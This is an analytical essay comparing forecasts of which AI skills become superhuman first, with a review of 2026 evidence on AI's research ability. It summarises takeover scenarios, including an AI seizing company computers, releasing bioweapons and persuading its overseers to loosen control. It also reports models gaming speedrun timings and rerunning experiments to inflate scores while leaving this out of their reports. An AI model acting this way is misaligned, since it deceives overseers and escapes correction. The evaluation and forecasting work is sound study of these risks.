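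Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. The share matters because an AI could find a counterexample by trying a vast number of candidates without understanding much. If a conjecture covers every number of some kind, a single exception refutes it, and checking the exception may take only a short calculation.

AI has therefore also become good at general proofs. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for only 42% of OpenAI's results, so the model also produced many results without a complete automatic check. Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to work that is harder to check. If they carry over to research taste, slow feedback will hold back automated AI research less than the table suggests.

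AI can still fail at problems whose solutions are easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their 668 places. A computer can check a grid almost instantly, but there are 2^446,224 possible grids, so random guessing is hopeless. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. Lean could check every proof, yet GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none.

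The AI-research-first hypothesis is only about capabilities that confer power, so superhuman mathematics doesn't refute it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understood them. Mathematical skill might still confer power indirectly, by helping with code-breaking or AI research.

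Hacking is a more serious challenge to the hypothesis, because it confers power and provides better feedback than AI research. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist was already describing AI as superhuman at parts of hacking. If only checkability mattered, AI should become superhuman at coding and hacking first, then at AI research as a whole, and later at persuasion and strategy. Expecting AI research to come before hacking requires another reason, such as the much greater effort that companies devote to AI research, or Anthropic's view that most progress in AI comes from routine engineering.

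## Which order do scenario forecasts from 2024 to 2026 assume?

In the best-known scenarios of rapid AI progress, AI masters skills in roughly the same order, starting with coding, then AI research, then almost everything else. Hacking doesn't fit this order well, because it has better feedback than AI research and uses many of the same skills as coding. Other forecasters expect AI to spread gradually through the whole economy and don't put any one skill first. The rapid-progress scenarios are stronger evidence for their order if their writers argued for it than if they just assumed it.

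### Two early scenarios

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of copies might then make ten years of progress in AI software in a year or less, and produce superintelligence before the end of the decade. In his account, advances in robotics and the other sciences, explosive economic growth and overwhelming military power all come after superintelligence. He suggested that even an early superintelligence could disable an enemy's forces by hacking, so hacking might matter sooner than new weapons.

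Aschenbrenner argued that AI research would come first because AI researchers can do all of their work on a computer. He acknowledged that robotics and laboratory biology might be hard to automate, but replied that AI doesn't need robots to automate AI research. This is a good reason to expect AI research before manufacturing or drug development, but not before hacking, persuasion or forecasting, which people can also do on a computer.

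In February 2025 the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer published a short story called *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. In the story, an AI takes over a company's software engineering and then its research. To pursue its own aims, it quietly gains control of the company's computers, helps to start a war between the United States and China, and releases biological weapons. Its other dangerous skills matter only after it has become superb at AI research. But Clymer wanted to show how a takeover could happen, and the story would work almost as well if the AI had learned to hack first.

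### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the order in much more detail. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models each help to develop the next. AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August. By November it is vastly better than any human researcher, and in December it is superintelligent.

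These dates were less certain than the title suggests. In a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought that events in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower than in the story.

The story has two endings, which split after October 2027. This table follows the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing ahead.

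| Skill | Earlier signs | When AI is superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Agent-1 solves well-specified problems extremely quickly in early 2026 | March 2027 |
| AI research | Agent-1 makes progress in AI software 50% faster in early 2026, and Agent-2 triples its speed in January 2027 | August 2027 |
| Hacking | Agent-1 is a good hacker in late 2025, and Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best humans in February 2027 | By September 2027 |
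| Politics | Tests reveal strong persuasion skills by October 2027 | November 2027 |
| Forecasting | Agent-3 gives OpenBrain strategic advice in mid-2027 but is not yet superhuman | About December 2027, when Agent-5 predicts political developments better than any lobbyist |
| Bioweapons | Agent-1 could substantially help terrorists in late 2025, and a version of Agent-3 could guide amateurs in July 2027 | No exact date, but AI is far beyond human geniuses in every field by mid-2028 |
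| Robotics | Little before superintelligence | 2028, with a million new robots a month by the end of the year |

In AI 2027, AI becomes superhuman at AI research three months before politics and about a year before robotics. It becomes superhuman at hacking soon after AI research, but its hacking gives its owner national power about six months before either milestone. In February 2027, OpenBrain can run thousands of copies of Agent-2 at once, enough to find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The US Department of Defense sees this as a critical advantage, although no single copy is as good as the best human hacker.

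### How the story dates hacking

The dates for hacking come partly from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), one of the story's supplements. Dean measured AI by its "hacking horizon". An AI has a hacking horizon of ten hours if it succeeds at half of the jobs that typically take a team of five top professionals ten hours, given the same time or money.

| Date | Hacking horizon of OpenBrain's best AI | Speed of AI software progress compared with no AI help |
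|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 1.3 times |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 times |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 5 times |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 25 times |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 1,000 times |

Dean also converted these horizons into numbers of top hackers. Five people working for five hours do about as much as three people in an eight-hour day, so he counted the AI of December 2026 as three top hackers on a day's work. On 200-hour jobs, he counted AI as less than one top hacker until some time after April 2027, then as ten by August. By these figures, AI matches top hackers on short jobs before it becomes a superhuman coder, and overtakes them on long jobs at about the same time as it becomes a superhuman AI researcher.

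The early figures have some evidence behind them. Dean extrapolated AI's scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, and expected AI to solve all of them by December 2026. Cybench can't measure progress beyond that point, so he assumed that hacking would keep improving in line with the speed of AI research. Hacking and AI research therefore take off together in the second half of 2027 because Dean linked them, and his method can't show whether one would improve faster than the other.

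In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist described AI as superhuman at parts of hacking, a year before Agent-4 reaches that level in AI 2027. If that description was right, AI gained these skills earlier, relative to its progress in AI research, than AI 2027 predicted.

### Why hacking before bioweapons?

Scott Alexander, a blogger on the team, expected hacking to be among the first AI skills to matter in world politics. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), he predicted that AI hacking would scare people before AI bioterrorism did, because AI was improving especially quickly at coding, which helps with hacking. He added that hackers don't need laboratory supplies and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

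Only Alexander's point about coding is a reason to expect AI to become good at hacking first. His other points would apply even if AI learned to help with cyberattacks and with growing dangerous viruses on the same day. A teenager with a laptop could use the hacking advice that evening, but using the virus advice would require equipment, materials and practice. His argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about which skill will have effects first than about which skill AI will learn first.

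He thought this order would help with biological safety. Governments would have to face hard questions about AI and security when it mastered hacking, so some rules might already exist by the time it could produce bioweapons.

The story is consistent with this. In it, AI can help terrorists design bioweapons from late 2025, but nobody carries out a major biological attack with its help. A major attack comes only in mid-2030, when a superintelligent AI releases a dozen engineered diseases to remove people who are in its way. Ordering capabilities by when they cause harm would put bioweapons last, even though AI had the relevant knowledge almost from the start.

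### Politics and robots

In AI 2027, Agent-5 is better at OpenBrain's internal politics than any group of people by November 2027. It persuades the committee that oversees it to give it more freedom, and then advises members of Congress and military leaders. It has had no explicit training outside AI research, but can quickly teach itself to surpass the top experts in other fields. The order depends heavily on the assumption that it can learn other skills this quickly. If political skill takes years of practice with real politicians, Agent-5 could excel at research while still being poor at lobbying.

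According to AI 2027, though, events could unfold in the same way if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The committee already wants to believe that the AI is safe, and China is only a few months behind. Changing the scenario's guess about when AI reaches superhuman political skill by a year would therefore make little difference to what happens.

Robots come later in AI 2027 because they have to be manufactured. In the scenario, superintelligent AI directs the conversion of existing factories in 2028, much as the United States converted its industry during the Second World War. Alexander gives the example of Willow Run, a factory Ford built for the American government, which was producing a bomber every hour three years after the original request. Superintelligence manages a similar change in about a year in the scenario, which Alexander himself doubted.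 If the conversion took longer, the gap between AI research and robotics would be longer too, but the order would stay the same.

### The case for coding, then research

Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons in a footnote why OpenBrain's models are best at AI research: the company focuses on this skill, it can train its models on its own large stock of code, and coding allows automatic feedback. The scenario therefore rests mainly on arguments about effort and checkable results that people also make outside it, so it adds detail to those arguments but isn't separate evidence for them.

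In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected coding ability to come before research taste because coding is easier to check and AI has plenty of human examples of it to learn from. The AI of early 2025 fitted this pattern, helping more with coding than with choosing experiments.

They were unsure how large the gap would be:

- They put a 15% chance on the first superhuman coder already being a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. People are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard, and a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in what they know.
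- They put a 55% chance on the coder lacking skills that better training tasks could teach. For example, a company could ask an AI to predict the result of an experiment before running it.
- They put a 30% chance on needing a scientific advance, perhaps because checking research is so much harder than checking code that existing training methods would fail.

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered the view that AI would take over general labour before AI research. They agreed that AI research requires a broad set of abilities, but expected it to be automated early because companies have strong incentives to automate it, the data are easy to get, and the work is mental rather than physical.

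*AI 2027* offers much less evidence on how AI research compares with other mental work. Lifland guessed that going from a superintelligent AI researcher, one vastly better than any human researcher, to full superintelligence would be about half as big a jump as going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, because many research skills would transfer. That single estimate covers law, diplomacy, biology and everything else together. Superintelligence includes AI research by definition, so the forecast could not have placed it before superhuman AI research.

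### The AI Futures Model's three stages

In December 2025 AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model. The new model has three stages:

- Coding. This stage ends with an automated coder. More computing power and better software make AI better at coding, which speeds up the research that produces the next improvement.
- Research taste. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher. It is shorter if the first automated coder already has good taste, if taste improves quickly, or if waiting for experiments doesn't waste most of the extra coding speed.
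- Self-improvement. AI now does the research by itself. The result is a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI then does more or better research, without needing more chips. The loop speeds up if AI's taste improves fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Otherwise it slows down, and reaching superintelligence may require more compute.

The original version used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI, to estimate when the coding stage would end. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a task takes a skilled human. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the length they thought an automated coder would need.

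A small change in how fast AI's time horizon grows can greatly change the forecast date for an automated coder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a time horizon of 8 hours and an automated coder needs one of 2,000 hours, about a year of human work. That takes eight doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the automated coder arrives in 32 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in about 23. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing how quickly the doublings speed up or slow down can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model doesn't distinguish coding from research taste, so it doesn't forecast which comes first.

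For the research taste stage, the forecasters had no long record of AI choosing experiments, so they estimated how fast its taste would improve from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on a variety of other measures. This is a reasonable stand-in, but taste could improve more slowly if most of those measures were easier to train for than taste.

The model mainly tracks how well AI can automate and speed up AI software research. It has no separate estimates for hacking, persuasion or biology. To estimate when AI will match top experts at virtually everything, the forecasters assumed that such an AI would come after a superhuman AI researcher and chose how much more capable it would have to be. They measured this difference in steps, each as large as the gap between a median researcher and the best one.

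The AI Futures Model can help estimate how long other skills would take to catch up if AI research came first, but it can't be used to predict whether AI research will come first, because it doesn't include the other capabilities that could. For example, if AI became the world's best lobbyist in 2028 while still wasting half its experiments on bad ideas, the model would include its weakness at research but not its skill at lobbying.

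### The dates keep moving

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts several times. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. A month later, Lifland revised the calculations after feedback, which made his dates noticeably but not greatly later, according to an update to its *Timelines Forecast*.

By December 2025, AI Futures Project was forecasting a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. Lifland's median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later. Kokotajlo's median was around 2029. He noted that the calculation gave 2034 if the time horizon kept doubling at a steady rate.

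Most of the delay came from better modelling, and new evidence about AI mattered less. With Lifland's settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before it mastered coding. The old calculation had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower growth in compute and staff added another year, as did accounting for the compute that experiments need. The rest came from new estimates for other settings, mostly for the time horizon trend.

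In August 2026 the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It now combines the time horizon with AI companies' revenue and with uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding. With Kokotajlo's median figures, a simple extrapolation of uplift reaches an automated coder in about 21 months, or spring 2028. Another forecaster put a 60% chance on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. A legal waiting period or an agreement between companies could delay an automated coder even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

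### How is AI 2027 doing so far?

In August 2026 the group also compared the story with events and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace. In the 16 months since April 2025, the world had therefore made about 11 to 14 months of the story's progress, which put it where the story was in the spring or early summer of 2026. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

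That is impressive for such a specific forecast, but the group graded its own work, and the result depends on which measures it included and how it combined them. The speed-up of AI research scored much worse than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

AI 2027's chapter for early 2026, on automating coding, held up well, but its chapter for the middle of the year did not, because the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects or made a huge effort to get more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also seemed less secure than OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, was supposed to be by then, since AI agents could get past their defences.

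An overall pace can't show whether skills are arriving in the predicted order, because AI could be ahead of the scenario in hacking and behind it in research taste, and the average might still be 80%. To test the order, the group would have to grade each skill separately. Based on evidence from September 2026, hacking would probably score higher than research taste.

### Forecasts without a research-first stage

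GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, focuses on automation across the economy and doesn't include separate dates for hacking or persuasion. According to AI Futures Project, its median settings put artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2034.

In GATE, investment determines how much AI software research happens. The feedback loop is therefore weaker than in the AI Futures Model, where better AI software directly produces more research. GATE's default settings also limit AI software to 10,000 times its present efficiency, while an older model by the researcher Tom Davidson allowed a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought Epoch's limit was far too low. A low limit makes GATE less likely to forecast that AI research will advance far ahead of other capabilities, just as the structure of the AI Futures Model guarantees a forecast in which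 general ability comes later. Epoch doesn't claim that GATE predicts well near or after full automation.

Two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued separately that most of AI's value would come from using it widely and that AI might take over general labour before AI research.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts even slower change. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise work around it. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them and getting people to adopt those products, and think the later steps will limit the speed of change. This is mainly a claim about AI's effects, so it could be true even if AI soon became superhuman at AI research.

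Narayanan and Kapoor also didn't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Those predictions conflict with the end of AI 2027, where Agent-5 is superhuman at both. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could become superhuman at AI research before persuasion simply because it never becomes superhuman at persuasion.

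### Comparing the forecasts

The scenarios that put AI research early are not independent. The same group produced AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model, and both Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI. That experience may have given them good information about a leading AI company's plans, but it may also have led them to overestimate how much the rest of the world would resemble AI research.

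| Forecast | First superhuman skill | What follows | Did the forecasters argue for the order or assume it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | AI research, starting from human-level AI researchers around 2027 | Superintelligence by the end of the decade, then robotics, other sciences and military power | They argued that AI research would come before physical work, but assumed that it would come before other work on computers |
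| Clymer's takeover story | Coding and AI research | Control of the company's computers, war and bioweapons | Mostly assumed, for the sake of the story |
| AI 2027 | Coding, in March 2027 | AI research and hacking by September 2027, politics in November, mass production of robots in 2028 | They argued for coding before research taste, tied later progress in hacking to AI research, and mostly guessed the rest |
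| AI Futures Project's model | Coding, around 2028 on Kokotajlo's figures from August 2026 | Research taste, then general ability | They argued for coding before research taste, but built in general ability after AI research |
| GATE | None in particular | AI takes over more and more of the economy's work, reaching general intelligence in 2034 | Assumed, since the model has no separate skills to put in order |
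| *AI as Normal Technology* | None in particular | AI spreads through the economy over decades | They argued for slow adoption, and predicted no superhuman persuasion or political forecasting |

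## How well can AI do AI research at the end of 2026?

AI can now do most of the engineering that AI research requires, and it beats human experts on some small problems with a clear score. It is much weaker at inventing methods and running whole projects. This fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's prediction that AI would become good at coding before it developed research taste, although the tests of research taste are few and small.

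### Engineering

METR's time horizons are the best long-running record of AI's engineering skill. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled human, ideally by timing people who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the human task time at which that chance is 50%, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

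These horizons doubled about four times in the fifteen months to November 2026. METR's figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

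Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. By March that forecast seemed much too conservative.

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough to tell the best models apart. Its collection contained 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to Cotra's post. If two later models solved all 19, they would get the same score, even if one failed at anything longer than a week and the other could do a year's work. The time horizon estimate was already imprecise for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

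Harder tasks are expensive to make. To time a month-long task, METR would have to pay an expert for a month, and the expert might fail. It therefore guesses how long many of the long tasks would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

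The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the figures for how long each task takes a human. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 40-hour horizon might be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

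Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, a task that takes a human 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive, but not the growth since GPT-5, because GPT-5's horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

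A larger doubt is that success on METR's tasks may not carry over to work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's chart with those implied by OpenAI's and Google's data on how they use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

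Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam estimates METR horizons from the models' scores on another index. But a real gap would not be surprising. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and a definite end, while a task at OpenAI may depend on things the researcher never wrote down. OpenAI also reports that humans often intervened in its longer tasks, which also suggests a real gap.

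### Improving a fixed score

Speedruns are contests to train a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible. They test more than ordinary coding because a faster method may require a new idea, but researchers can still check the result by timing the run.

One speedrun uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The record for training a network on a single Nvidia A100 chip to classify 94% of them correctly was 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 cut this by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds. It trained the network first on shrunken pictures, which take less computation, and then on full-size ones. People had already used this trick in contests with larger pictures, but no public CIFAR-10 solution used it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the trick but never tried it, and neither beat the record.

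Fable's improvement looked much bigger before people checked it. By the contest's clock, its code was 22% faster than its starting solution. But Fable had moved some of the work to before the clock started, looked for unusually fast machines, and let the chip cool for 60 seconds before each run. It seemed to distinguish these changes from those that made training more efficient, since it called only the latter "genuine".

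Results also depend heavily on the starting point. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made no improvement when they started from the record, but they improved an older 2.59-second solution by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training. A researcher who ran only the second test could have concluded that they were about as good as Fable.

Results on the nanoGPT speedrun, which involves training a small language model as fast as possible, are hard to compare for similar reasons. Using AI from 2025, Si and colleagues cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human solution takes 2.1. Measured in minutes saved, the AI made 48% as much progress as people did (16.2 minutes against 33.8). If every halving of the time counts equally, the AI made only 21% as much progress, because people halved the time about four times and the AI not quite once.

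*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tested by the AI company Prime Intellect in 2026 beat the company's human baseline on nanoGPT. AI had improved in the meantime, but a large automated search against one company's baseline is also a different test from a race against the best human solution. Results also depend on the starting code, the human record, how progress is counted and how much computing the agents may use, so two speedrun studies a few months apart can report very different shares of human progress without AI having improved nearly that much.

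### Training a smaller model

In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training is the stage that gives a model particular skills and behaviour after it has learned to predict text. According to The Decoder, a researcher gave Sol a brief prompt telling it to find the right settings, choose the chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running properly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said this work might previously have occupied a team of senior researchers.

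Sol did less than this suggests. Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, explained that most of the settings already existed because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol. Sol adapted them for Luna and ran the job. Liu thought that without Sol, the work would have taken two staff researchers about two extra weeks.

Saving two weeks of skilled work is useful, and few companies would let an AI run a training job for a commercial product unless they trusted its engineering. But Sol didn't have to decide what Luna should learn or think of a better way to teach it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the whole family of models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although it rated them High for hacking and for biological and chemical risks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document doesn't mention Sol's work on Luna.

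### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can come up with a new training method and make it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The researchers chose a recent human method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing method, without internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

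Neither came close to SDPO. Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower, and the extra computing time can make a method look good. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

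The models' own reports gave a very different impression. When the models stopped making progress, both reran almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so running a useless method ten times and keeping the best result will look like an improvement. The models' reasoning shows that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its own reruns out of its report. Both models also wrote at length about mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had borrowed from.

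If a company gave a hundred projects to agents like these, its researchers would have to check all hundred. That could take so much time that the company would be better off running fewer projects with people in charge.

Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They no longer had to think of the idea, so the test mainly measured whether they could make it work. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. So besides lacking ideas, the models struggled to get a good one to work, which is surprising given how well they do on engineering tasks.

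InnovationEval is a hard test, and SDPO is only one method. Epoch picked SDPO because it had worked, whereas most new ideas in machine learning fail. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might also have found nothing as good. The results show that these models can't reliably match a successful human invention, but they don't show how the models compare with a typical researcher trying to make one.

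### Whole projects

Some AI systems have written papers that passed peer review. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop, and another system, Zochi, got a paper into a major language conference with some human help. But peer review at AI conferences is a noisy test. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

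Kirgis and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions. One question was how language models' "personas" are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given a different kind of data from before.

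Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of AI use, extra money for chips and full web access. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went very well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all of the technical problems they met, including four rented machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues instead identified five weaknesses in how the agents did research:

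- They didn't know what a publishable result requires. They tested reasonable ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and then presented the failures as important findings. The author Viet Nguyen called one such conclusion "a huge leap".
- They responded unimaginatively to criticism. When AI reviewers found flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design.
- They didn't go back after reaching a dead end. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.
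- They used their resources badly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both agents spent less than half of their AI budget.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers were too long for the conference, which would have rejected them without review.

To check whether a better model or different software would have helped, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They saw almost all of the same problems, so the failures are less likely to be specific to Opus 4.8. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. The study also covered only two research questions. The team plans to test Fable 5 and other newer models on more papers.

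These agents were more honest than the ones in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent experiments, and the agents often replaced exciting claims with duller ones that the evidence supported. This may be because a paper has no running score. In both InnovationEval and the CIFAR-10 speedrun, models were trying to improve a score, and they inflated it when they ran out of real improvements.

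A more recent test, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), supports the overall result. It gives agents 12 hours and powerful Nvidia chips for each of 25 machine learning research challenges, and the agents have to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested in November fell below the target.

### Research taste

AI is best at research taste when somebody else has narrowed down the options. In the experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems sometimes beat human experts at choosing between two research ideas. Lin and colleagues' predictor was initially right 72% of the time. With a predictor that accurate, a company that could test only one idea from each of 100 pairs would choose the better one about 72 times, compared with about 50 times by guessing.

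That could save a lot of computing power, but it is only part of research taste. A predictor can pick the better of two ideas even when neither is worth testing. A researcher also has to come up with the ideas and decide when to abandon a line of work, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst.

AI may be better at recognising poor research than at avoiding it. In the shadow evaluations, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. It noticed many of the same faults as the human authors, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents then treated serious and trivial problems as about equally important.

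If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train agents in research taste, much as they use automatic tests to train them in coding. The shadow evaluations don't show whether AI reviewers can tell the difference, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design task is better evidence about AI research ability, because designing tests is a routine part of a researcher's job and METR's staff know what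 a useful test looks like.

### Above, near or below the experts?

These ratings are rough, since few of the tests gave people and AI the same task under the same conditions.

| Part of AI research | AI compared with human experts | How fast AI has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a fixed score | Above on some small problems | In 2025 AI was far behind the best human solution on a small language model, and in 2026 agents beat one human baseline |
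| Well-specified engineering | Near on tasks of up to about a working week, but less reliable on real work inside companies | From about 2 hours to about a working week in fifteen months |
| Running a known training method | Near, if most of the settings already exist | Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's index of AI research skills |
| Choosing between two ideas | Near, and sometimes above | Unclear, because the tests differ too much |
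| Inventing a method | Below | Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than those of a year ago, but InnovationEval has only one set of results |
| Running a whole project | Well below | Unknown, because nobody has repeated the shadow evaluations over time |

Measured progress has been fastest on work that a program can check, as Wei's law predicts, but progress on such work is also the easiest to measure. AI could be improving quickly at running projects without anyone having good figures for it, and two shadow evaluations in one summer can't show a trend.

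How close AI is to replacing researchers depends on how much of AI progress requires open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is improving well-defined scores. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from making things bigger and fixing what breaks, AI can already do much of what matters. But it would still fall short of a superhuman AI researcher, which has to match the best human's research taste, and the agents in the shadow evaluations couldn't produce one acceptable paper.

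## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI can speed up a research project without being able to finish one alone. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the best published estimate, but it is very uncertain and much of the evidence behind it is secret. Other figures for how much AI helps range from 1.04 to 12 times, largely because they measure different things.

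### Code, coding, research and models

A claim that AI is speeding things up could refer to any of these (the examples are invented):

- More code: a company's staff produce eight times as much code as they used to.
- Faster coding: an engineer writes a program in one hour that used to take four.
- Faster research: a team finds out in two weeks whether an idea works, when it used to need three.
- Faster improvement of models: a company's models gain as much ability in six months as they used to gain in nine.

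A large speed-up in coding may bring only a small one in research. Suppose a 40-hour project is half coding and half other work, such as choosing the experiment and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the project takes 30 hours, so research is 1.3 times as fast. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 22 hours, so research is 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding becomes instant, the other 20 hours of work remain, so research at most doubles in speed.

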